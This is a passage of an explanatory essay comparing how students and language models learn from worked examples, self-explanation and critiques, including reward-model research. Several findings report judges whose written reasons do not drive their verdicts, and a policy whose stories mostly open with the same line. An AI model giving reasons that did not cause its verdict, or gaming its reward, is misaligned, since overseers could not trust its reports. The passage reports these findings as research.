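The last step holds because an average can't be larger than the root mean square of the same numbers. When p is 0.001, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most 0.03. Averaging over n attempts multiplies the ratio by √n, so the signal matches the noise only when √n × √p reaches about 1. One usable estimate of which way to adjust the policy therefore takes about 1/p attempts, or 1,000. A policy that succeeds one time in ten needs about ten attempts, so the search takes the most attempts at the beginning, as it does for a novice.

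The derivation assumes that the policy hardly changes while it collects its attempts, and that failed attempts get no reward. A reward model that scores one bad story 0.2 and another 0.4 provides some guidance even if neither is good. The argument therefore applies best to problems with a right answer or tasks with a pass mark, and less well to training on graded scores.

Many current methods have the policy attempt each problem several times and subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets +7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. If all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. At a success rate of one in a thousand, all eight attempts fail in 99.2% of groups.

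### Critiques that make success less rare

If a critique raises the success rate to one in five, the policy will need about five attempts to write a correct solution instead of 1,000. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, from March 2026, includes a direct test of how much critiques help. The researchers chose 500 maths problems that a small model, Qwen-3-8B, had failed on all four attempts. They then gave the model different kinds of help and four more tries at each problem.

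| What the model received | Problems solved at least once | Correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that its solution was wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Its other failed attempts | 18.8% | 6.65% |
| A critique by a much larger model | 27.6% | 17.00% |
| Other failed attempts and critiques | 30.4% | 17.55% |

The second row helps separate search from information. The model wrote those attempts itself, so they gave it almost no new information except that they were also wrong. They still helped it solve nearly a fifth of the problems, perhaps because it could reuse sound steps from several failures. The zero in the first row is suspiciously low, though. A model that fails a problem four times will sometimes solve it on a fresh attempt, so showing it the failed solution may have led it to repeat the same mistake. A better prompt could narrow the gap between verdicts and critiques.

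The paper's training method, GOLF, uses this kind of help to find successful answers. For each request, the policy writes eight answers, and a judge model gives each one a verdict and a critique. GOLF puts the failed answers and their critiques into one prompt, from which the policy writes eight revisions. If all the original answers failed and a revision succeeds, the revision replaces one of the failures, and the policy learns to give that answer to the original request without the critiques. GOLF also trains the policy to revise answers.

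The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 chat requests and compared GOLF with a baseline that used only the verdicts from the same judge. On one test, GOLF reached the baseline's final level in 80 training steps, a 2.25-fold saving. The savings on two other tests were 2.3-fold and 2.1-fold. But GOLF generates 16 answers to each request at every step, while the baseline generates eight, so a 2.2-fold saving in steps is about a 1.1-fold saving in answers.

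Most of the difference in final quality remained when the baseline also wrote 16 answers. Its average score over five tests rose from 38.8 to 41.1, compared with 49.6 for GOLF, although more than half of the remaining gap came from a single test. The evidence that GOLF led to a better policy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it learned faster per answer, which is weak.

Other results fit the idea that GOLF works by making success less rare. Adding successful revisions reduced by about 32% the share of groups in which every answer failed. When the researchers added the best revision to every group, including those that already had successes, the average fell to 36.0, below the baseline. In the chat tests, leaving out the critiques lowered performance by 18.9%, and leaving out the other failed answers lowered it by 12.2%, so both helped.

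GOLF's results in mathematics are weaker evidence about explanations. The smaller of two models scored 49.2% on a set of competition problems, compared with 42.7% when trained on verdicts alone. But the "critique" in this training only told the model that its answer was wrong and gave the correct one, without any reasons or steps. The correct answer could still make the search easier by letting the model recognize which lines of reasoning led to it, although the prompt told it not to work backwards.

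### What search costs a student and a model

An explained step removes some of the search in both settings, but search hinders learning for a different reason in each. A beginner who works out that x = cd − b may learn little from her success, because the search has taken up her working memory. In Song and colleagues' derivation, a policy learns from a correct solution however it found it, but correct solutions are rare and each one gives a noisy signal.

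The two accounts therefore predict different effects from more practice. A developer with enough computing power can run thousands of attempts at once, collect the few successes and average out the noise. If cognitive load theory is right, a student who does more unaided problems will still learn slowly, even if she gets them all right. Worked examples should help her while she is solving by search and stop helping once she has a schema, which is how the theory explains expertise reversal. Rare success is hardly a problem for a policy that already succeeds half the time, whether or not it has anything like a schema.

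Noise also affects students less. Training a policy makes small adjustments to a very large number of parameters, and it takes many attempts to separate the useful adjustments from the accidental ones. A student can read one worked example, decide that the order of operations matters and the choice of letters doesn't, and use the method on the next problem.

### Does presentation overload a language model?

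Language models may have a closer counterpart to cognitive load than rare success. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Gupta, Liu and Zou looked for one by keeping a problem the same and changing only its presentation. Their prompts contained several problems, and the model had to answer one of them. They tested five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on maths word problems, chains of reasoning and analogies.

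When the sentences of all the problems in a prompt were shuffled together, average accuracy on the maths problems fell from 89.5% to 55.1%. When the models had to infer part of a reasoning chain that the prompt had previously stated, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 54.4%. Larger models had similar trouble with realistic documents. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models had to find clauses in legal contracts, and their average score fell by 26.9 points, to 47.5, when the prompt included 50 passages instead of one.

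These drops resemble the effects of extraneous load in people, but the cause may be different. A model can still access the whole prompt while it answers, whereas a student forgets what she can't keep in mind. In one test, models had to remember a sequence of three words while solving a problem, similar to the tasks psychologists use to occupy people's working memory. This had no noticeable effect on maths accuracy (88.3% without the words and 88.5% with them), but it lowered accuracy on analogies by 6.5 points.

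Gupta and colleagues also tried to measure load inside the models. They trained a small classifier on 30 features of a model's internal activity to distinguish easy presentations from hard ones. Harder problems lowered accuracy by 16.9 points in maths and 56.6 in analogies but barely changed the classifier's score, so the classifier was not just detecting how hard the problems were. But when the researchers left one kind of bad presentation out of training, its accuracy on that kind was often close to chance. "Load" in a model may therefore be several separate problems. Adjusting the models' internal activity to lower the score improved their answers to questions about long documents by only 0.42 points on average. This is weak evidence that whatever the score measures causes the errors.

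None of these experiments trained a model on the tasks. They show that presentation affects how well a model performs, while cognitive load theory is mainly about how much a student learns. A model could do badly on scrambled problems and still learn as much from training on them, or even get better at handling disorder. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on clear solutions and another on scrambled versions of the same solutions, then testing both on new, clearly written problems. They would also need to give people the same materials, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work.

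### How researchers measure load, and whether they can refute the theory

Critics of cognitive load theory argue that researchers often infer load from the result it is supposed to explain. If students learn less, the researchers conclude that the lesson overloaded them. An independent measure would avoid this circularity, but the usual one is a questionnaire that students fill in after the lesson. In the version Hahn and colleagues used, students show high extraneous load by agreeing that the explanations were ineffective for learning, and high germane load by agreeing that the session improved their understanding. Both items measure how well students think they learned rather than how full their working memory was.

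Answers to the three questions on extraneous load also correlated poorly with each other. Their reliability was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is usually taken to mean that almost half of the variation in the scores was noise. The worked-example groups did not report significantly less extraneous load than the group with lecture notes, but this is little evidence against the theory because the measure was so noisy.

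Defenders can point out that the questions on the other two kinds of load were more reliable, at 0.77 and 0.89, and that the questionnaire's three-part structure has held up in other subjects. Researchers can also track effort during a task, for instance by measuring how much a learner's pupils widen. The evidence for the worked-example effect itself comes from test scores, so it doesn't depend on the questionnaires. But those scores don't confirm the theory's explanation of the effect, since the examples might help for another reason.

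A second criticism is that the theory can accommodate almost any result. Prompts to self-explain made worked examples less effective, which a supporter can attribute to extraneous load, but if the prompts had made the examples more effective, a supporter could have credited germane load. A teacher cannot use either explanation to predict whether a new prompt will help.

In 1988, Tarmizi and Sweller gave students six pairs of geometry problems about circles. One group solved all of them, while the other received the first problem in each pair as a worked example. Atkinson and colleagues report that the examples brought no significant advantage on any measure, and that the students who had only solved problems were faster on the final test. Tarmizi and Sweller attributed the result to split attention. The students had to look back and forth between a diagram and a separate text and combine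 the two in their heads, which used up the memory that the examples should have saved.

This explanation could have been an excuse for a failed experiment, but it led to a testable prediction that the same examples would work if the text were inside the diagram. In two further experiments, students given the combined version did better than both students given separate text and students who only solved problems. Ward and Sweller found much the same in 1990 with high-school physics classes.

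## The view that students learn by explaining to themselves

A worked example saves a student from having to search for a method, but it rarely gives the reason for each step. According to the third explanation, the student learns by working out those reasons herself. If this is right, two students can read the same page and learn very different amounts, and a teacher who writes out every reason may be doing the work that students would have learned from.

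### Strong and weak students reading the same examples

The founding study, *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989), followed eight students with no college physics through part of a university physics textbook. They worked in the laboratory for 8 to 29 hours over several weeks and had to answer questions on each chapter correctly before moving on. They then studied three worked examples on Newton's laws while thinking aloud, and afterwards solved 19 problems, twelve modelled on the examples and seven harder ones from the end of the chapter.

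The researchers then divided the students into the four highest scorers and the four lowest. They counted a comment as an explanation if it had any real physics in it, which excluded paraphrases and remarks such as "I'm going to reread it".

| | Stronger four | Weaker four |
|---|---|---|
| Score on problems like the examples | 96% | 62% |
| Score on end-of-chapter problems | 68% | 30% |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
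| Explanations per example | about 16 | about 4 |
| Explanations based on Newton's laws, per example | 4.75 | 0.7 |

Both groups said about as much while solving problems, so the stronger students were not simply more talkative. The groups also started with a similar grasp of Newton's laws. Before seeing the examples, students in each group could state an average of 5.5 of the laws' 12 components.

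Other differences could explain the result. The researchers had chosen students with a range of college grades, and stronger students may explain more and also solve more problems. The correlation between explanations and scores on problems similar to the examples was 0.76, but with only eight students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95.

A better test is to prompt only some students to explain. Chi, de Leeuw and others did this in a 1994 experiment in which 14 pupils explained a text on blood circulation and ten reread it. The explainers' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the readers' by 22. All the students who explained the most came to understand that blood passes through the heart twice on each circuit, but many of the others did not. This comparison has the same weakness as the 1989 study, because nobody assigned students to explain a lot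 or a little. The explainers also studied for an extra hour, and some came back for a second session, so Bisra suggests that they may also have gained from spreading out their work.

### Four ways that explaining could help

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and the worked example from the algebra class can illustrate them all: 2(x + 5) = 16, so 2x + 10 = 16, so 2x = 6, so x = 3.

**Filling gaps.** The third line follows from the second only if you subtract 10 from both sides, a step the example leaves out. A student who asks where the 10 went can work out the missing step and use it again. Textbooks leave many such gaps. In one of the physics examples, a weight hangs from a knot where three strings meet, and readers are told to treat the knot as "the body" without being told why. The choice matters because the three forces cancel out at the knot. Researchers who later reanalysed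 the 1989 recordings attributed most of the benefit of explaining to filling gaps, a little to better schemas and hardly any to better use of analogies.

**Linking steps to principles.** The student may also ask why she is allowed to subtract 10. Two equal quantities stay equal if you subtract the same amount from both, and the same principle covers adding, multiplying and dividing. Hausmann, van de Sande and colleagues (2008), in *Productive Dialog During Collaborative Problem Solving*, quote a physics student making this kind of link. She had watched a solution that added 180 degrees to the angle of an electric field to get the angle of a force. She admitted that she didn't fully understand the step, then reasoned that the force must point opposite to the field. Students can make such links before they master the principle. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a follow-up to the 1989 study,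 found that explaining the lines of an example helped students to complete a partial understanding of the principles behind it.

**Noticing conflict.** A student who thinks that the 2 multiplies only the x will expect the second line to be 2x + 5 = 16. She may miss the 10 if she only reads the line, but to explain it she has to discover that her rule is wrong. Many students miss such conflicts. In the 1989 study, 85% of the weaker students' remarks about their own understanding were positive, compared with 53% of the stronger students', although the weaker students' later scores showed that they had understood much less.

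What the learner explains also matters. In a 1995 experiment by Siegler, some five-year-olds tried each problem and then explained the correct answer, while others explained their own answer before learning whether it was right. The children who explained correct answers later solved substantially more problems. Those who explained their own answers did no better than children who explained nothing, probably because they spent much of their time justifying mistakes.

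After several algebra examples, a student may ask what they have in common and conclude that the number outside a bracket multiplies everything inside it. Williams and Lombrozo argue that explaining pushes people to look for broad patterns like this. In a 2010 study, they showed people eight robots of two types. Body shape, which was easy to see, sorted six of the robots correctly, while foot shape sorted all eight. People who had to explain why each robot belonged to its type discovered the foot rule more often than people who described the robots.

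The same habit can do harm. From 2(x + 5) = 16, our student might conclude that after expanding a bracket she should always subtract the number next to the x term. This rule fits every example with a plus sign but fails on 3(x − 2) = 12, where she has to add 6. In 2013, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested people on tempting patterns that had exceptions. Those who explained as they learned did worse than those who only thought aloud, apparently because they held on to the pattern for too long. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since extra effort or attention alone would not have made the explainers worse. Prompts to explain are therefore risky in subjects with many irregular cases, such as English spelling.

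### A program that studies physics examples

VanLehn, Jones and Chi (1992), in *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect*, implemented the gap-filling account as a computer program called Cascade. Its simulated strong student tries to derive each line of an example from rules it already has, while its otherwise identical weak student accepts each line without trying to derive it.

One line in the strings example gives the horizontal part of a force F as −F cos 30°, where the string pulls up and to the left at 30 degrees. Cascade would derive this as follows:

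1. It finds a general rule that the horizontal part of a force is a sign, times the size of the force, times a trigonometric function of the angle. It then tries to prove each piece.
2. If it has no rule that produces the minus sign, it goes back and looks for another way to derive the line.
3. If every route fails, it tries rules that are too general to be reliable, such as the idea that one quantity often takes its sign from another.
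4. It finds that the force lies nearest to the negative half of the horizontal axis, which would account for the minus sign.
5. It stores a narrower rule, that the horizontal part of a force takes the sign of the nearest half of the axis, and keeps the rule if it can now derive the whole line.

One student in 1989 arrived at this rule after searching a table of trigonometric identities and a table of cosines without success. In the simulations, Cascade started with this rule because the textbook had covered it, but it learned other rules in the same way.

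A beginner can't explain some lines of an example. None of the eight students could say why the knot should be the body. In such cases Cascade assumes the example is right and stores a rule to do the same in similar problems. The students seemed to do this too. When they later met problems with three strings and a knot, they all looked back at the example and chose the knot as the body.

As expected, the version that derived each line learned more rules from the examples. To the surprise of VanLehn and colleagues, it also learned more rules from the problems that followed, although both versions solved problems in the same way. They traced this to Cascade's record of which rule it used to find each quantity in an example. When several rules can apply to a new problem, Cascade first tries the one that worked in the similar example. Without either this record or the ability to learn new rules,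 the program could not reproduce the difference between strong and weak students.

The third explanation therefore overlaps with the second, because explaining an example also shortens later searches. The students' behaviour fits this account. Stronger students looked back at the examples 2.7 times per problem and read one or two lines each time, while weaker students looked back 6.7 times and read an average of 13 lines, often starting from the top.

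Cascade shows that the gap-filling account can work, but it is weaker evidence that students learn this way. VanLehn and colleagues designed it using recordings of the same students whose behaviour it was meant to reproduce. It also stores every step of every derivation, and they acknowledge that even the best students can't remember that much.

### Choosing among thousands of explanations

A beginner may also find more than one explanation for a step. The 10 in 2x + 10 = 16 could be 2 × 5 or 5 + 5, and a student who settles on 5 + 5 will turn 3(x − 2) into 3x − 4.

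Lee, MacLellan and Weitekamp (2026), in *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures*, built a model of how learners might narrow the choice. Their main example is a step in applying Pythagoras's theorem, in which c² = 5² + 12² becomes c² = 25 + 144. The model represents both lines as trees, with each operation branching into the numbers it acts on, and matches the parts that play the same role. It copies c² and the plus sign because they have not changed. Since 25 has replaced 5², the model first tests whether 5² equals 25. If that test had failed, it would have tried other numbers and operations in the first line, starting with the nearest in the tree, then numbers or operations missing from that line.

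The model found both powers at its first attempt, for a total of two calculations. A search in random order needed a median of 884. Over 70 such steps, 120 numbers changed, and the results were:

| Order of search | Intended explanation found before any other | Calculations tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32 of 120 | 39,194 |
| Random, but visible numbers and operations first | 62 of 120 | 6,714 |
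| Full model | 104 of 120 | 2,442 |
| Matched part first, then nearest numbers, with operations in random order | 104 of 120 | 854 |

The comparison with a random search makes the model look better than it is, because no student would try −5 squared before 5 squared. A search that tries visible numbers first is a fairer baseline, and the full model tested 64% fewer calculations than that search. A simpler version did as well with about a third of the calculations, although the full model needed fewer on problems with many competing operations. Lee and colleagues also chose steps in which one arithmetic operation explains each changed number, so the results may not extend to steps that combine several operations.

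They have not yet tested the model on people. It predicts that students will prefer explanations that use nearby parts of an expression, and will make mistakes when the number they need is far away or missing. Researchers could check this by moving the number while keeping the arithmetic the same. If the prediction holds, it would help show why some students who explain examples to themselves still learn the wrong rule.

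### The average effect of a prompt

In most later experiments, as in the one from 1994, researchers prompt one group to explain and give another the same material without prompts. Bisra's meta-analysis combined 69 effect sizes from 64 reports, with 5,917 participants. About 90% of the studies assigned people to groups at random, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the results. The average effect was g = 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). The effects varied widely, and chance accounted for only about a third of the variation.

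| Task or prompt | Average effect (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Task: studying a text | 0.79 | 14 |
| Task: solving problems | 0.48 | 20 |
| Task: studying worked examples | 0.36 | 8 |
| Prompt: define or elaborate on a concept | 0.87 | 13 |
| Prompt: explain a part of the material | 0.68 | 12 |
| Prompt: justify a choice or decision | 0.42 | 20 |
| Prompt: comment on one's own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |

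The differences between tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the type of prompt mattered. Prompts about concepts worked better than prompts about the student's own planning or performance. This fits the mechanisms above, since a student can describe how she planned her work without explaining any of its steps.

Each of Bisra's effects comes from comparing two groups in the same study, one with prompts and one without. Barbieri and colleagues, who found that worked examples helped less when they came with prompts, were comparing different studies. Bisra's smaller effect for worked examples is therefore better evidence about the prompts themselves, and it suggests that they add a modest benefit.

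The average says little about ordinary schools. A 2017 meta-analysis that covered only mathematics found smaller effects, especially when students took the test a week to a month later:

| What the test measured | Effect on the same day | Effect after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a procedure | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Understanding concepts | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Adapting a procedure to new kinds of problem | 0.46 | 0.32 |

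Only nine experiments included a delayed test, and only the last of the three delayed effects was distinguishable from zero. Just seven took place in real courses, four with computer tutors and three in college classes, so there was almost no evidence from school classes working on paper. In real courses, the effect on understanding concepts was 0.15, which could easily be zero. Across all settings, prompts improved understanding more when students were also trained in how to explain, or could choose an explanation from a list or fill in the blanks in one.

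### Would someone else's explanation do as well?

The studies so far don't show whether students benefit from producing an explanation or just from having one. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out that the early research compared self-explanation with no explanation. The students who explained also had more material to learn from. If the extra material is what helps, a teacher could provide it, and the third view would become a version of the first, in which words help because they carry information.

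Bisra tested this by sorting the studies by what the comparison group received. Prompts had an average effect of 0.67 when that group received no explanation and 0.35 when it received a written one. On these figures, about half the benefit comes from the content of the explanation, which a teacher can supply, and half from the student producing it. But the 0.35 estimate rests on only six effect sizes and 573 people, and its confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.53.

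Wittwer and Renkl found a different result in 2010. They reviewed studies of supplying explanations with worked examples, six of which compared this with prompting students to self-explain. On average, neither group did better. The two meta-analyses may differ because Bisra included other tasks, such as reading a text, where prompts seem to help more. For worked examples, the case for having students write their own explanations is weak.

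Experiments have produced mixed results. Kwon and colleagues found that students learned more by writing whole explanations than by filling in small blanks in ready-made ones. De Koning and colleagues found that students who received explanations were better at drawing inferences than students who explained to themselves, but found no difference on tests of memory and transfer. Neither result is surprising if students often explain badly. Students' own explanations suit what they already know but may be wrong, whereas supplied explanations are at least correct.

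In an experiment by Schworm and Renkl, students given only self-explanation prompts did better than students who could also ask for a written explanation. Schworm and Renkl suggest that students make less effort when they know an answer is available. Cho and Jonassen had better results when they prompted students to compare their own explanations with a supplied one. The order may explain the difference, since a student who has to write her own explanation before she sees the teacher's can't use the teacher's to avoid the work.

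### Is it just extra study time?

Explaining takes time: in one experiment by Berthold and colleagues, students prompted to explain took about 75 minutes, compared with about 45 for students without prompts. The stronger students in the 1989 study by Chi and colleagues also spent nearly twice as long on each example. Chi and colleagues dismissed study time as a shallow explanation because it doesn't account for what the students did with the time. That is a reasonable point about mechanism, but a teacher with a fixed hour needs to know whether students would learn more from explaining or from extra practice.

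Bisra compared studies by how long each group took. The average effect was 0.72 where the explainers took longer and 0.41 where both groups took about the same time, but the difference is not statistically significant. The effect of 0.41 is clearly above zero, though it comes from only five studies with 291 people. Of the 69 effect sizes, 47 had no usable information about time. The mathematics meta-analysis also found no reliable difference between studies that controlled for time and those that did not.

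These comparisons don't settle whether students learn by explaining to themselves, because the results also depend on what the other group did with its time. A group that only rereads a page is easy to outperform. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson gave some elementary-school children extra problems to solve while others explained, and found little difference between the groups. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson also found no advantage for explaining when the comparison group had more practice.

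In April 2026, Chen, Tang and colleagues reported a test with better support for the explainers in *Practice Less, Explain More*. Ninety-two adults recruited online completed the study, which included 60 minutes of practice in introductory calculus. One group only solved problems. Another also chose the reason for each answer from a menu of three. The last group wrote their own reasons, and a language model marked each one, commented on it and asked for a revision if necessary. After two failed attempts, it showed them a correct explanation.

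| Group | Problems completed in 60 minutes | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 58.9 | 75.2% | 84.6% |
| Reasons chosen from a menu | 43.8 | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| Written reasons with feedback | 16.9 | 76.0% | 85.2% |

The practice group needed 3.5 times as many problems to improve as much as the group that wrote reasons, but writing reasons saved no time.

Even the finding that students who wrote reasons needed fewer problems is uncertain. The study had no group that solved 17 problems without explaining anything, so it can't rule out that the practice group learned most of what it did from its first 17. The study was also small, and after adjusting for earlier scores, the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anything from about 7 points in favour of practice to 9 in favour of writing reasons.

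Chen and colleagues did find one advantage for writing reasons. Some test questions asked whether a function had a slope at a certain point but left out the information needed to decide, so the right answer was "not enough information". The people who had written reasons explained their answers to these questions better, by 11.9 percentage points (p = 0.03), but were not significantly better at choosing the right answer. The researchers had predicted an advantage on such explanations, which makes a fluke less likely, but it was the only significant result among ten comparisons on the transfer questions.

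People who spend an hour writing explanations and having them corrected should also get better at writing explanations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the advantage came from writing the reasons, from the model's comments or from seeing the correct explanation. To separate these effects, they suggest adding groups that receive only the feedback or a limited amount of it.

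## Models that write the explanation themselves

Writing explanations may help models as well as students. Some reward models write a critique of an answer before they score it, and some policies learn to predict the critique that their own answer will receive. Both often do better than models trained on verdicts alone. But in many of these experiments the model also learned from critiques by a stronger model or a person, so it is hard to separate the benefit of writing an explanation from the benefit of being given one.

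### Learning without new information

A learner can learn by explaining something to herself, even though she receives no new information. Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, argues that people often have information in a form they can't yet use. For example, it is hard to tell whether a long Roman numeral is even, but easy once you rewrite it in ordinary digits. Explaining can likewise turn something a learner half knows into a statement she can reason from.

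Lombrozo finds the same process in language models. When a user asked GPT-4 whether 420 is 60% of 700, it answered no, calculated that 60% of 700 is 420, and corrected itself without feedback. Written steps may help partly because models link facts more reliably when they often occur together in the training data. A reward model may have no direct link between the words "Jacob Zuma" and a low score, but it can write down who the president is, then that the answer names someone else, and then that the answer is wrong.

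GPT-4 got one question right this way, but its parameters stayed the same, so it might make the same mistake in the next conversation. A student who explains a step should still benefit next week. Developers have to train a model on the explanations or on their results to give it a lasting benefit.

### Critique-out-Loud

An ordinary reward model judges an answer in a single pass, without writing anything down. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) kept the layer that lets a language model write text and added a scoring layer beside it. Their model writes a critique of an answer, then calculates a score from the prompt, the answer and the critique. Training took four steps:

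1. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote two answers. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters chose the better one and wrote a critique of each.
2. The future reward model learned to imitate the large model's critiques.
3. It then wrote its own critiques of the same answers, which replaced the large model's critiques in the training data.
4. The researchers added the scoring layer and trained the whole model to rank the answers while it continued to practise writing critiques.

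The last step minimised a sum of two losses:

loss = ranking loss + λ × critique loss

The ranking loss is the usual one, except that each score also depends on a critique. The critique loss is the negative log probability that the model assigns to the critiques in the data, and λ sets the weight of this loss. Without the critique loss, the model might lose its ability to write critiques.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 preference pairs, the critiques raised average accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. When Ankner and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt, the chosen answers' win rate against a stronger model rose by only 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively.

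The ordinary reward models in this comparison never saw the large model's critiques, so some of the gain may come from the large model's knowledge. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (2025) describes a method without an outside teacher. The reward model writes its own critiques, a filter removes the poor ones, and the model then learns to produce both critiques and scores. It was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and language-model judges. This is better evidence that a model can benefit from its own explanations.

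### Later generative reward models

A generative reward model is a reward model that writes text. Many have no scoring layer and give their verdict in words. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that GenRM, an early system, treated scoring as predicting the next token.

*Think Twice* (2025) reports that reward models that wrote a critique before scoring closed some of the gaps but did not consistently outperform ordinary reward models. Models trained to reason at greater length outperformed both kinds, but only above 14 billion parameters. One reasoning model with 7 billion parameters did worse than even the weaker ordinary reward models.

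Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, improved on this by rewarding a model's reasons as well as its verdict. They used preference pairs for which human experts had written reasons, which they split into checklists of separate points. During training, the reward model lists its own reasons, most important first, and then chooses an answer. A second language model matches these reasons to the experts' list, and no reason can match more than one point. The reward is:

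reward = average precision × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Suppose the experts gave four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. One out of one reason is correct at the first match and two out of three are correct at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. Moving the third reason up to second place would raise this to 0.5, so the model learns to put the important points first.

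The resulting model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content, and 82.0% on JudgeBench. Training on verdicts alone gave scores 3 and 7 points lower. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists scores of 82.6% and 73.4% for one of the better ordinary reward models, which has 8 billion parameters. That model differs from the critique-writing one in more than the critiques, so the comparison with verdict-only training is fairer. But that comparison also tests the effect of extra information, because the model that did better had learned from the experts' reasons.

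### Is it just extra computation?

A model that writes a few hundred words before scoring does far more computation than one that scores in a single pass. The words themselves might hardly matter, just as students who explain may gain mainly from the extra study time.

One way to test this is to compare models that all write critiques. Ankner and colleagues trained a version of their model without step 3, so the scoring layer learned from the large model's critiques. This version still wrote a critique before each score, which took roughly the same computation, but accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger. The smaller model was then about one point less accurate than an ordinary reward model that wrote no critiques. It had learned to score using the large model's critiques and then had to use its own, so the extra computation was evidently not enough to improve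 accuracy.

Writing more critiques also added little. Ankner and colleagues had the model write up to 16 critiques of each answer and averaged the scores. Accuracy rose by at most 0.70 points on reasoning questions and did not improve on other kinds of question.

The 8-billion-parameter model with critiques beat the ordinary 70-billion-parameter model on chat and safety questions, two of the four categories. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If a prompt and answer take 500 tokens and the critique takes 300, the small model uses 8 × 800 = 6,400 units and the large one uses 70 × 500 = 35,000. At those lengths, the small model would have used about a fifth of the computation.

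*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also compared several ways to train one 4-billion-parameter judge of short stories. Every version wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two stories, and the researchers measured how often it agreed with a larger judge.

| Training | Agreement with the larger judge |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitating its own reasoning from successful cases | 60.7% |
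| Imitating a larger model's reasoning | 64.7% |
| Trial and error, with a reward for each correct verdict | 83.2% |

The untrained judge could already write reasons, yet it reached only 60% agreement. What it learned during training mattered much more. But none of these studies tested a reward model that wrote irrelevant text of the same length before scoring, so extra computation could still account for part of the gain from critiques.

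### Do the written reasons drive the score?

A model can write a critique before giving a score without the critique influencing the score. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, two OpenAI models had to choose between two sets of adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both chose the set that the human expert preferred. The stronger model, o3, matched three of the expert's four reasons and wrote that the other adverts broke the limit and left out the product's name. The weaker model, o3-mini, matched none of the reasons, praised the emoji and accepted a heading that described the adverts as under 100 characters.

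Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that models often reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. They compared models' critiques with the main points of human critiques of the same answers. Among correct verdicts, the share with a flawed critique was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small open model trained as a judge. The problem was rare in mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A judge with two options can guess correctly half the time, so a reward for the right verdict often reinforces a bad critique. Some of the "flawed" critiques may have been reasonable, though, because people can prefer the same answer for different reasons.

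*Faithful or Fabricated* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this more directly on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models compared two paraphrases of the same summary, each labeled with a supposed author. When true labels replaced false ones, 76% to 85% of the verdicts changed, even though the texts were the same. Telling the models to reason about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference. When the models had to write notes with quotations first and score the summaries using only those notes, 5% to 22% of the verdicts changed. Reasons can therefore influence a verdict more if the model has to commit to them first. The study gives no confidence intervals, and larger models may be harder to mislead.

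People also give reasons that did not cause their behaviour. Lombrozo describes a child who checks inside her shoe before putting it on because she has seen her parents do so. When someone asks why, she says she is looking for spiders. That isn't why she checks, but it may be why her family does, and she has now learned it. A reward model might likewise write a sound critique that had no effect on its score. The critique could help a policy that reads it, but it wouldn't improve the score. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) notes that little is known about how better reasoning affects the score, and describes a way to train both towards one objective.

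### Better judges that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues trained some judges to reason in writing before choosing the better of two stories and others to choose straight away. The labels came from a larger judge, itself trained on Reddit votes. The judges that reasoned agreed with the larger judge more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but their reasoning did not help train policies, which is the purpose of a reward model.

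Policies trained by these judges then wrote new stories, which the larger judge rated. In seven of eight pairings, the judge that gave only a verdict produced the better policy at its peak. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% agreement, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

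This result may not mean that reasoning makes a judge worse at training policies. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the larger judge also gave verdicts without reasons, so it may have shared the verdict-only judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues asked another model to compare the stories, it preferred those from policies trained with the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one pairing, 94% of the supposedly better policy's stories began with the same line. The experiment is stronger evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories poorly predicts how well it will train a policy.

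### Learning to answer without the critique

A policy could also learn from explanations during training and then answer without them, as a student does in an exam. Song and colleagues tested two ways to do this. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attempted a problem. The critic, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote a critique of up to 200 words, and the policy tried again with the critique in its prompt. The researchers then measured how well the policy did on its first attempt at new problems, before any critique.

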